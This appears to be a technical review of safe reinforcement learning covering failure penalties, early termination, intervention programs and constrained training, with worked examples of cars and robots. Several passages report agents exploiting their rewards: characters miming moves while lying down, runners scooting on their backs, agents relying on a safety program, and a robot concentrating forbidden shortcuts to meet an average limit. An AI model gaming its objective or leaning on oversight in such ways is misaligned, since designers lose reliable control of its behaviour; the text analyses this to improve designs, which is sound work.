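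The required penalty also depends on the ordinary reward. In a second example, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 point only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 point for being near that height at any speed, the required penalty was 111, because the satellite could collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. When the reward subtracted points for speed and thrust, the required penalty was 136.

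No penalty can prevent failure if the agent starts outside the kernel. The agent can only postpone the failure, and discounting gives it a reason to do so, since a penalty of 173 counts as only 63 if it comes a hundred steps later. A car that is certain to crash would therefore try to delay the impact, even if crashing sooner did less damage.

Both proofs also assume exact values. Changing a neural network's estimate for a state where failure is unavoidable usually changes its estimates for similar safe states too. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the values.

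### When chance affects the outcome

Even a careful driver on a real road has some chance of a collision. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of failure. They considered undiscounted tasks in which a policy that never reaches a terminal state has an unboundedly negative return, which rules out a car that avoids collisions by staying parked.

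They calculate the penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps to an ending, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, find the state where their probabilities of avoiding failure differ most. Controllability, written K here, is the smallest of these differences. The penalty has size

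(R_max − R_min) × D / K

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that reward is more negative. A large D means that a longer route may forfeit more reward, so the penalty has to compensate for more. A small K means that choosing the safer policy changes the failure probability only slightly. The agent then avoids only a small fraction of the penalty by choosing well, so the whole penalty must be larger.

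In their small example, the goal is two steps from the start, an unsafe state is one step from the start, and each ordinary step gives −1. If transitions are deterministic, going to the goal has a return of −2, while entering the unsafe state has a return of −1 unless the designer adds a penalty. D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives 2, and any larger penalty makes the agent go to the goal. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) gives a similar interpretation for deterministic environments. If the penalty for a bad region is a multiple of the reward lost per step, that multiple is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid the region.

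Now suppose that the first action has the opposite effect with probability 0.25, and that the agent fails to advance from the middle state with the same probability. K falls to 0.5 and the formula gives a penalty of 4, but comparing the two policies directly shows that any penalty above about 2.3 is enough. The paper's theorem that every penalty below the formula's value leaves the optimal policy unsafe therefore seems to be wrong. Some smaller penalties also worked in the paper's own experiments. The formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty than as giving the smallest one.

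An agent usually can't calculate D or K, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest values seen so far. They compared this estimate with fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where random actions replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimate balanced safety and learning speed well. With more randomness, the estimated penalty grew, but the agent still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

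The researchers also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with any collision ending the episode. Over ten training runs, a standard algorithm and two methods that used a separate cost to limit collisions all had fairly high failure rates. Using the estimated penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered the return. They describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

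### A penalty sets an exchange rate

Most designers would accept some added risk of failure for a large enough gain in reward, and a finite penalty allows that trade. If a failure lowers the return by L, counting both the penalty and the lost future reward, the agent will accept an added failure probability of up to g/L for a gain of g. With L = 173, a gain of 1 justifies an added risk of about 0.58 percent.

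A 0.58 percent risk adds up because the car can make many such choices on one trip. If it accepts that risk 100 times, its chance of crashing is about 44 percent. The acceptable risk is higher when the crash is delayed. If the crash comes 100 steps after the choice, its discounted loss is 63, and the same gain justifies a risk of about 1.6 percent. Doubling L halves the acceptable risk, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

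Thomas and colleagues outline a way to extend their guarantee to random outcomes. Let p be the risk the designer tolerates, and let q be the minimum probability that an action with risk above p leads to failure within H steps. Their penalty formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so the dangerous actions have to be clearly more dangerous than the tolerated ones. For example, with p = 0.01, q = 0.8, H = 10 and the same rewards as before, the one-off penalty is about 39 instead of 10.6. They state that q can't exceed p, which would make the condition impossible to meet. This seems too strict, since q can exceed p if there is a gap in risk just above the limit. There is no such gap where risks vary continuously, as they do with speed or following distance.

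A penalty also can't reliably enforce a limit such as "fail at most 1 percent of the time". Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can either stay safe for no reward or earn 1 point and fail. Its discount factor is 0.1, and its limit on discounted failure risk is 0.01. The best policy within that limit takes the unsafe action 10 percent of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the unsafe action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so always failing is as good as the policy the designer wanted. A designer who wants to allow limited risk needs a separate constraint.

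### The crash risk that driving rewards accept

The exchange rate gives a way to check a reward before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied it to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, the latest from 2020, and studied ten of them in detail. For each reward, they estimated the undiscounted return of three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They then solved

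return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

for p, the probability of arriving at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. Suppose a crash has a return of −10, parking −5 and arrival 10. Then p is 0.25, so the reward favours driving as long as fewer than three trips in four end in a crash. On a one-kilometre route, that is one collision every 0.83 kilometres.

This calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the trip that crashes halfway a higher return than staying parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly, but still favored driving over staying parked at crash rates far above those of human drivers. Even the strictest reward favored driving up to a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

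The collision penalties were often small compared with the other rewards. One reward function subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but added the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second. At 30 km/h, the speed reward offset the penalty in a third of a second.

The strictest reward, used in the LeTS-Drive system, subtracted 0.1 every tenth of a second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions for a 40-metre route, the return is about −31 for arriving and −120 for standing still until the two-minute limit. Their appendix gives −516 for a crash, but this appears to leave out the speed term, which would bring the return to about −2,342. Even with that larger penalty, driving is as good as standing still if the car crashes once for every 25 arrivals, or about once per kilometre.

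These figures describe the rewards, and a trained car may crash less often than its reward would make worthwhile. The calculation also ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Still, a reward that is higher for a drive certain to end in a crash than for staying parked gives the learner the wrong goal, however well it performs.

Some more recent work adjusts the ordinary reward instead. For example, a 2025 traffic-simulation method by Konstantinidis and colleagues keeps the average reward at a chosen target, which roughly fixes how much future reward a vehicle loses in a collision. But such a target doesn't determine what crash rate is acceptable either.

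Knox and colleagues suggest measuring the whole reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a benefit of $1 justifies an added one-in-11.6-million risk of death. If a reward of 1 represents one cent's worth of a passenger's time, the matching penalty for a fatal collision is 1.16 billion.

### What very large penalties do to learning

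Penalties of this size are hard to learn from. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts and the penalty is 10,000. The penalty lowers the manoeuvre's average return by 10, but the whole loss falls on one attempt in 1,000, so the learner would need about 100,000 attempts to estimate the average to within about 1 point. With a penalty of 173, it would need about 30. A single crash can also produce such a large error that correcting it disturbs the network's estimates for ordinary driving, where actions may differ in value by only a point or two.

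Large penalties can also stop the agent from exploring. For example, a beginner driving agent might earn 100 points for arriving, lose 1,000 for crashing, and crash on half its trips. Driving then returns −450 on average, while staying parked returns 0. Staying parked is the better choice while the agent drives this badly, but it then gets no practice and can't improve. With a penalty of 50, driving would return 25 on average and the agent would keep practising.

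Knox and colleagues discuss this as a possible defence of low collision penalties, but they don't measure how often cars get stuck. Massiani and colleagues say, citing earlier work, that excessive penalties can harm exploration and make the problem numerically difficult. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the safety limits and outperformed some methods designed for constraints, so penalties don't necessarily cause these problems.

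Besides the lava experiment, there is more direct evidence that large penalties make agents cautious and slow to learn. Thomas and colleagues found that increasing the penalty C substantially reduced violations but made their robots learn to earn reward more slowly. In their theory, the agent also assumes the worst of several predicted outcomes, but using the average worked better in practice. They think the worst-case version was too conservative and harmed exploration.

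Knox and colleagues argue that the true penalty shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value during training. In the example above, a policy that crashes on only 5 percent of trips has an average return of 45 even with the full penalty of 1,000, so driving now has a higher return than staying parked.

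## What an agent learns, and misses, when failure stops training

Ending the episode at a failure also keeps whatever would have happened next out of the training data. This can help, since the aftermath of a failure is often useless for learning the task. But the agent never learns what a failure leads to, or what it could still have done about it.

### Why designers stop at a failure

*DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements such as walking, kicking and backflips. At each step, a character earned more reward the more closely its movement matched the recording. An episode of walking or running lasted 20 seconds, but if a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground, the episode ended early and the character got no reward for the remaining time.

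The character picks 30 actions a second, so a 20-second episode has 600 steps. Early in training, a character that falls after one second and can't get up would spend 570 of those steps on the ground. Most of the training data would then show it struggling to get up, and the network would use much of its capacity to model those states. If each episode ends at the fall, the same 600 steps contain 20 attempts at the movement.

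The researchers trained characters with and without early termination, then tested all of them without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, early termination raised the score from 0.38 to 0.79 for a backflip, from 0.36 to 0.82 for a sideflip and from 0.36 to 0.85 for a spinning kick. The walking score barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.98, presumably because the character soon learned to stay upright even without early termination. Most of the paper's figures each come from a single training run, although the researchers report consistent behaviour across several runs.

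Early termination removes both useless data and the reward that a fallen character could still earn. Without early termination, some characters lay on the ground and mimed the movement. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each effect.

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, proposed ending episodes before anything has gone wrong. An expert usually visits only a small part of the possible states. For example, a robot crossing a cluttered room does not need to enter the room next door. A supervisor can press an emergency stop when the robot leaves the useful states, or a program can learn the boundary of those states from recordings of an expert.

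Their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gets no reward after a stop, so being stopped is never better than continuing. With a reward of −0.5 per step, as in the earlier car example, the same emergency stop would let the agent avoid further negative rewards.

Stopping early may rule out some good behaviour, but the possible loss has a limit. Let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode of H steps. Then

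expert's return − best return with stops ≤ H × Σ h(s)

where the sum covers every state that triggers a stop. The sum is at least as large as the probability that the expert would be stopped, and a stop can't cost more than the H points available in the whole episode. With 200 steps and a sum of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points. If the expert never visits the excluded states, the best policy with stops does at least as well as the expert.

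In exchange, the agent has fewer states to explore. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a bound on how much reward an agent loses while learning. One term of the bound grows with the square of the number of states and the other with its square root, so excluding half the states cuts the first term by 75 percent and the second by 29 percent.

One experiment used a grid of slippery ice with holes that are very hard to leave. Half the squares, those the best policy was least likely to visit, became emergency stops. With these stops, two standard algorithms learned far faster over 100 trials and ended with only slightly less reward. Excluding too many squares cut off the way to the goal. Recordings of as few as ten expert attempts were enough to place the stops well.

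In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agents trained with stops also ended up better than the others. Many of those trained without stops never learned to run and instead flipped onto their backs and scooted along, which the stops prevented. But the researchers had set the limits for stopping by training several policies without stops and recording the best one. The saving in samples doesn't count the samples used to train those policies, so it holds only if a competent demonstrator already exists.

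### What the agent never experiences

When a failure ends the episode, the agent's policy network gets no training on the states that follow. A car trained this way may still hit something after deployment. If it ends up damaged and stopped across two lanes, its network will still output steering and throttle commands, but nothing in its training has made those commands sensible.

The agent also gets no practice recovering from failure. *DeepMimic* addressed this by training separate policies to get up from lying face down and face up. These needed 49 and 66 million steps, about as many as the 61 million for walking. When a character falls, a combined controller compares its policies' value estimates and usually selects the right get-up policy.

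The agent also doesn't learn to limit the damage. Suppose a car is one second from an unavoidable collision, and any collision gives a reward of −10. Braking might reduce the impact speed from 60 km/h to 20, but the penalty is the same, so the agent has no reason to soften the impact. It may still have a reason to delay it, as in the previous section.

The same problem affects decisions made well before a crash. Suppose a car approaches a narrow gap with an expected future return of 80. If it slows to walking pace, it has a 20 percent chance of scraping a barrier. If it keeps its speed, it has a 10 percent chance of a serious crash. Both failures end the episode with a reward of −10, so each lowers the return by 90 points, 80 from lost future reward and 10 from the penalty. The expected loss is 18 for slowing down and 9 for keeping speed, so the agent learns to keep its speed.

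One remedy is to scale the terminal penalty with severity. If the serious crash gives a reward of −1,000, the expected loss from keeping speed rises to 108 and the agent slows down. The LeTS-Drive collision penalty described earlier works this way, rising from 1,500 at 1 metre per second to 225,500 at 15 metres per second.

Scaling has two weaknesses. The program must calculate severity when the episode ends, and by then it may have data on the impact speed but not on whether the car would have bounced into a pedestrian. The agent also still loses 80 points of future reward for the scrape, although a real car with a scratched door can usually drive on.

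Letting the episode continue after a scrape removes that second distortion. The agent then loses only the penalty of 10 for a scrape, so slowing down has an expected loss of 2. Maintaining speed still has an expected loss of 9 because a serious crash ends the episode. The agent therefore slows down, even though a scrape and a serious crash carry the same penalty.

### Forgetting what failure was like

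An agent that learns to avoid a failure also stops collecting examples of it. Many algorithms learn from a buffer of recent steps. If the buffer holds a million steps and the agent crashes once every 100,000 steps, only ten of the stored steps are crashes, and a random batch of 32 includes one about once in 3,000 updates. If the agent stops crashing altogether, new steps eventually overwrite even those ten. Updates based on ordinary driving then keep changing the network's estimates for dangerous states, with no crash examples to correct them, and the policy may start crashing again.

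*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a simple game. The player moves left or right on a slope and earns more reward the higher it climbs. If it goes over the top, it falls and the episode ends. A good policy moves right when the player is below some height and left when it is above. The value-learning algorithm DQN quickly found a nearly optimal policy. It then alternated between that policy and one that always moves right, and it kept falling at a constant rate however long training continued.

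Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty doesn't keep an agent from forgetting its failures, since the penalty disappears from the replay buffer along with them. Keeping every past step only delays the forgetting, because failures become an ever smaller share of the data. Continuing the episode after a failure wouldn't prevent it either, since a careful agent would still stop reaching the failure states.

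Their method, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise danger. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer and outputs F(s), the estimated probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. The program never deletes states from the danger buffer, which stays small because catastrophes are rare.

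The learning target for an ordinary step then becomes

y = r + max Q(s′, a) − λF(s′)

where Q(s′, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in the next state. The number λ sets the strength of the fear penalty, and training raises it gradually from zero. In the slope game λ was 40, so a state with an estimated danger of 0.3 lowered the target by 12. The agent receives this penalty before the failure, while it can still turn back.

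In the slope game, every agent with intrinsic fear soon stopped falling. In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the successful agents had a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for ordinary DQN. When k was small, some runs failed. In those runs, the danger estimate rose above 0.5 only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In successful runs, the estimate was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual warning. The researchers therefore set k to 20.

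The method also raised the score in three Atari games, though not always by making the agent safer. In Asteroids, the agent scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it lost lives at about the same rate as DQN. It seemed to have fewer catastrophes at first, then went back to accepting more of them for a higher score.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the best policy's average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is how often that policy visits dangerous states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 40 the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5 percent. The best behaviour may well be close to danger, as in the paper's example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave.

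The danger network learns from labels that mark every catastrophe as 1, so it does not distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash. The labels also depend on how skilled the policy was when it failed, so a bend that the agent could not survive at 50 km/h as a beginner stays in the danger buffer after it has learned to take the bend safely. The method also needs some warning before a catastrophe, so it may fail in tasks where a single action can cause one from any state.

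### Ending the episode at an intervention

Intrinsic fear learns to predict catastrophes from examples, so the agent must first experience some. On a real robot, even the first few may do too much damage. A safety program can step in before a failure, but the designer then has to decide what the agent should learn from the intervention.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, treat an intervention as the end of the episode. Their algorithm, SAILR, has a backup policy that is reasonably safe from the starting state but need not perform the task well. Before each action, SAILR estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and the backup policy controls everything after it. It then subtracts the probability of failure if the backup policy takes over immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the backup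 policy takes over.

For example, suppose the program intervenes when the agent's action would raise the probability of failure more than 5 percentage points above the backup policy's. If the action raises it from 2 to 10 percent, the program intervenes. If the action raises it from 60 to 62 percent, the program lets the agent act. A rule based on total risk would intervene in the second case, although the backup policy would lower the risk by only 2 percentage points.

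The backup policy then brings the real robot to safety, but the learner's data doesn't include those steps. In that data, the blocked action gives a reward of −1 and leads to an absorbing state with a value of zero.

A penalty of 1 is enough here, though it is much smaller than those in the previous section. Rewards are never negative and every state has at least one allowed action, so an agent that always picks allowed actions has a return of at least zero, while a blocked action is worth −1. The earlier formula also shows that any penalty above zero is sufficient when rewards are between 0 and 1 and there is no delay between the unsafe action and the penalty.

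This reasoning fails if some states have no allowed action. The agent may then enter such a state for the reward it collects on the way, even though intervention is unavoidable there. An external kill switch can create such states, since it may act in ways the agent's own controls can't.

SAILR also comes with a guarantee for the trained agent after the safety program is switched off:

failure probability ≤ backup policy's estimated failure probability + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

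Here σ measures how far the program may underestimate risk, and ε is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return under the penalised endings. The failure probability is discounted, so later failures count for less.

In practice, the bound is useful only when the threshold and the shortfall ε are very small. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the failure probability. The shortfall is measured in return, which can be as high as 100, so a policy within 1 percent of a best return of 100 could still have ε = 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. A more general version in the same paper divides ε by the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 10 would make this term ten times smaller if the agent learned equally well. It may not always do so, for the reasons given in the previous section.

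Safety also limits performance. If the best policy would trigger the safety program with a probability of 1 percent, the trained agent may lose up to 2 points of return, because it never learns what happens after the intervention. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues report that SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as standard methods for safe learning. Its policies performed well and could run safely without the safety program.

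### When the agent comes to depend on the safety program

Many designers instead let the episode continue and use run-time assurance, a program that checks each action and replaces it if it would be unsafe. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test how this affects learning. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions.

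The table gives results for agents trained with PPO and a program that simulates the future and hands over to a backup controller when necessary. During training, some of these agents received a small penalty whenever the program intervened. After training, the researchers tested each agent with the program on and off.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with program on | Success with program off |
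|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without the penalty learned to depend on the program. If such an agent approaches too fast, the program slows the spacecraft, the docking succeeds, and the learning algorithm credits the action the agent proposed, so the agent has no reason to learn to slow down. The car in SUMO likewise learned to rely on the simulator to brake.

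Penalising interventions reduced the dependence but didn't reliably remove it. Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. In the docking task, the penalty was small, at 0.001 for each step with an intervention, so an agent that needed help on all 1,000 steps would lose 1 point, the same amount it would gain by docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties.

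They also found that safety programs that hand over to a backup controller at the last moment generally produced better agents than programs that keep making small corrections. The researchers think this is because a late intervention leaves the agent more freedom to explore. The method that most consistently produced good agents used no safety program in training and penalised violations. This is an option only where violations in training do no harm, as in a simulator. Otherwise, the researchers recommend using a safety program and penalising its interventions.

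### Learning from a rescue

SAILR discards what happens after an intervention, and ordinary run-time assurance can credit the agent with corrections that it didn't make. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, try to use the whole episode without giving the agent that false credit. When a walking robot leaves a safe region, defined by its height and tilt, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns it to a standing position. The agent then resumes control in the same episode, which ends only if the robot falls.

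To learn from such episodes, the algorithm counts all the rewards but adjusts only the actions that the agent chose. If R is the safe region and G the return, the direction in which to change the policy is the average over episodes of

Σ 1[sₜ in R] × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × G

The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change to the network that would make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The bracket is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it, so the estimate omits these terms for the recovery policy's actions. The estimate is still unbiased for the return that the agent and the recovery policy earn together, because changing the agent's network doesn't change the recovery policy. If the agent often leaves the safe region, the return it would earn on its own may differ.

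The algorithm also calculates the value of a rescue directly. The robot earns no task reward while the recovery policy is in control, so a successful rescue of k steps is worth γᵏ times the value of the state where the agent resumes. If that value is 80, γ is 0.99 and the rescue takes 20 steps, the rescue is worth about 65, so the agent loses about 15 points for needing help. SAILR would value the same blocked action at −1, a loss of about 81. SafeExplorer therefore assigns different values to a quick rescue, a slow one and a fall, while SAILR assigns every intervention the same value.

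Finally, the agent learns to imitate the recovery policy, but only from rescues that succeeded. This gives it the recovery practice it would miss if the episode ended instead. As training goes on, the safe region grows and the agent has to handle more situations itself.

The researchers tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each, and compared it with ordinary PPO.

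| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including falls while training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer comparison for anyone who has to train the recovery policy from scratch and will use it only once. The larger reductions apply if a recovery policy already exists. SafeExplorer roughly matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three robots, and earned much more on Ant and Go1. But it did not always have the fewest falls. Two methods that limit falls with a separate cost, without a recovery policy, had similarly few falls on HalfCheetah, and one of them also did on Ant, though both earned less reward.

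Imitating only successful rescues made a large difference on Ant, where the recovery policy is weak and 8.7 percent of rescues ended in a fall. All ten runs reached the target reward with selective imitation, compared with at most two of ten without it. Two other methods, which treated the recovery policy's actions as the agent's own, had more than 50,000 falls on Ant and did worse than PPO with no recovery policy. In a further test on a walking robot, a very poor recovery policy caused about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the agent from learning the task.

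The Go1 agents still depended partly on the recovery policy. They earned less reward with it switched off, and it was still in control on about 5 percent of their steps at the end of training. The Ant agents still walked well without it. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system. All their tests were in simulation.

### When to stop and when to continue

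Hamilton and colleagues distinguish between failures a system can recover from, such as breaking a speed limit, and failures it can't, such as a crash. They argue that a simulation should end at a crash, even if a simple simulator would let the vehicle drive on. Otherwise the agent has to learn how to behave in a situation that could not occur in reality.

They also end the pendulum task once the pendulum tilts too far, although it could swing back up. Continuing would add a second task, swinging up, to the one they wanted to study. The same reasoning supports ending a backflip episode when the agent falls. In both cases the designer wants to train one skill, and time spent after the failure leaves less time to practice it.

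Continuing the episode after a failure makes more sense if the deployed system will have to act afterward. A car that drifts over a line has to steer back, and one that scrapes a barrier has to stop safely or drive on. A walking robot that falls in a warehouse has to get up without hitting anyone. Continuing is also better if the agent can still affect how bad the outcome is, but only if the simulator models the damage well enough to score it. Otherwise, the agent will learn from an inaccurate aftermath, and it is safer to end the episode with a penalty scaled to the severity at impact.

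A designer can also train recovery separately, as *DeepMimic* did for getting up. SafeExplorer similarly trained its recovery policies on episodes that began in widely varied poses. Separate training keeps futile recovery attempts out of the main task's data, but it requires training a second policy and deciding when it takes over. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest training with emergency stops at first and then continuing in the full environment, so that the agent encounters the excluded states once it is competent. Another option is to let the simulation continue after a failure but reduce the reward the agent can still earn.

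When an agent trains on a real machine, a safety program has to intervene before a failure happens. Whether to end the episode at each intervention depends mainly on whether the program will still be there after deployment. Ending the episode gives the agent a strong reason to avoid needing interventions, so it suits an agent that will run without the program. If the program will stay, the episode can continue after the rescue, as long as the learning algorithm doesn't treat the program's actions as the agent's own.

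## Penalties and constraints for unsafe actions that do not end the episode

When a violation doesn't end the episode, the agent can keep earning reward, so only an explicit penalty or constraint discourages the violation. The earlier formulas for terminal penalties don't give the right size for this penalty because they apply only when a failure stops the agent from earning more reward.

### What a shortcut is worth

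Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each delivery, with no discounting. If it keeps to the permitted route, it makes five deliveries in a shift and earns 50 points. If it cuts through a forbidden zone, such as a school playground, it makes seven deliveries and earns 70. It spends three steps in the zone on each delivery, for a total of 21.

If the first entry ended the shift, the robot would have no reason to enter the zone, because it would lose the delivery it was carrying and every later one. When the shift continues, the shortcuts add 20 points, so the robot gains from them if the penalties total less than 20. The break-even penalty is 20/21, or about 0.95, for each of the 21 steps in the zone, or 20/7, about 2.86, for each of the 7 entries. At 0.90 per step, the penalties total 18.9 and the robot still gains 1.1 points.

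These figures depend on what the robot gains, not on the harm it might do. If a delivery later becomes worth 20 points, the break-even charge rises to about 1.90 per step, and a charge of 1 no longer keeps the robot out. A very high charge would allow for such changes, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, warn that excessive punishment can make an agent too conservative to explore.

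The same calculation applies to driving simulators. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists a default penalty of 5 for hitting another vehicle and a reward of about 1 for each metre of progress. The default settings also end the episode at a crash, but a designer can turn that off. If the penalty stayed the same, about five metres of further progress would then offset it.

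### Charging by entry, by step or by severity

Serving all seven customers through the zone earns the robot 20 points more than the permitted route, before any charge. A charge of 3 per entry and a charge of 1 per step both keep the robot out, because seven crossings of three steps each add up to 21 under either charge. The charges have different effects if the robot can change how it uses the zone. It could cross in two steps instead of three, which would lower the per-step total to 14 and make crossing worthwhile, while the per-entry total would stay at 21. Or it might find a route that enters the zone once and runs along it for 30 steps to serve all the customers. That route would be worthwhile under the per-entry charge, which would total 3, but not under the per-step charge, which would total 30.

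| Use of the zone | 3 per entry | 1 per step | 2 per entry and 0.7 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven crossings of three steps | 21 | 21 | 28.7 |
| Seven fast crossings of two steps | 21 | 14 | 23.8 |
| One entry, 30 steps inside | 3 | 30 | 23 |

A penalty per entry gives the robot no reason to leave the playground once it is inside. A penalty per step encourages it to speed through, which is probably more dangerous than crossing slowly, and stopping to let a child pass results in a larger total penalty. Combining the two penalties deters all three routes in this example, though a different shortcut might still get around the combination.

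Scaling the penalty by severity comes closer to what the designer cares about. The penalty could rise with the robot's speed and its closeness to people. But the robot can then still gain from mild violations. If it loses 0.2 points for each step along the empty edge of the playground, it loses 4.2 points over 21 steps and keeps 15.8 of its extra 20 points. That is acceptable if the edge is harmless, but not if the rule exists because the robot's sensors sometimes miss children. A robot can also reduce a severity-based penalty by approaching people from the side where its sensors work worst.

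Researchers often avoid these choices by recording a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, as Zhang and colleagues did in all their tests. This makes tasks easier to compare, but a light touch receives the same cost as a hard impact, and resting against an obstacle for several steps adds up to a higher cost than hitting it once.

It is also easy to confuse the number of unsafe events with the number of steps they last. OmniGibson is the simulator behind BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household tasks for robots. According to its description, OmniGibson's *max_collision* rule ends an episode once the robot has collided more than 500 times. But the code adds 1 to the count on every step in which the robot is touching something other than the floor, so a robot that leans against a wall for 501 steps triggers the rule with a single collision.

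### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer may find it easier to say how much violation is acceptable than to say what each violation is worth in deliveries. A constrained Markov decision process allows this by keeping the cost separate from the reward. The agent's task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost in an episode, and d is the limit, or budget. If there are several rules, each can have its own cost and limit.

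In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation for research on safe exploration. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, which OpenAI released in 2019. Agents trained in Safety Gym without constraints scored high returns by taking unsafe actions, according to Packt's *OpenAI releases Safety Gym for prioritizing safety exploration in reinforcement learning*.

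Constraints can also reduce the work of tuning rewards. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report that engineers training a walking robot often balance ten or more reward terms, which can take months. Many of these terms penalize the robot for exceeding a hardware limit. The researchers replaced them with constraints, such as a maximum joint speed, whose values have physical units and can come from the robot's description file. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with only three reward terms, and retuned only one coefficient.

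A limit also stays the same when the reward changes. If the delivery robot may spend at most 9 steps per shift in the zone, that limit still applies when deliveries become worth 20 points each.

But the limit applies to an average, so the robot doesn't have to spread its shortcuts evenly across shifts. A budget of 9 steps allows an average of three shortcuts per shift, and the robot could take all seven shortcuts on three shifts out of seven and none on the others. Its expected cost would then be 21 × 3/7 = 9, exactly the limit, and its average return would be about 58.6. On 43 percent of its shifts, it would spend 21 steps in the playground, more than twice the budget.

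Many papers discount the cost as well as the reward, which weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a forbidden step 200 steps into the shift counts as only 0.13. The robot could meet the limit by saving its shortcuts for the end of the shift.

### Training with a multiplier

The most common way to train under such a limit turns it back into a price, but one that the program adjusts during training. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

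L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The learner improves the policy for the current λ, which amounts to giving the agent a reward of r − λc at each step. After measuring the average cost Ĵ_c of recent episodes, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d))

where η sets the size of the change. The price goes up while the agent is over budget and comes down when it is under.

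Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, d is 9, and the delivery robot always switches to whichever of its two original routines earns more at the current λ. At first it takes every shortcut and spends 21 steps in the zone, which is 12 over budget, so each update adds 0.12 to λ. After eight updates λ is 0.96, just above the break-even value, and the robot stays out. It is now 9 steps under budget, so the next update lowers λ to 0.87 and the robot goes back in. From then on, it takes the shortcuts after three updates in every seven.

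The average cost over this cycle is 9, as the limit requires, but no single policy in the cycle has a cost of 9. If the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the robot will take either all the shortcuts or none. Massiani and colleagues found the same difficulty with fixed penalties, since under any one penalty the robot prefers one extreme or the other.

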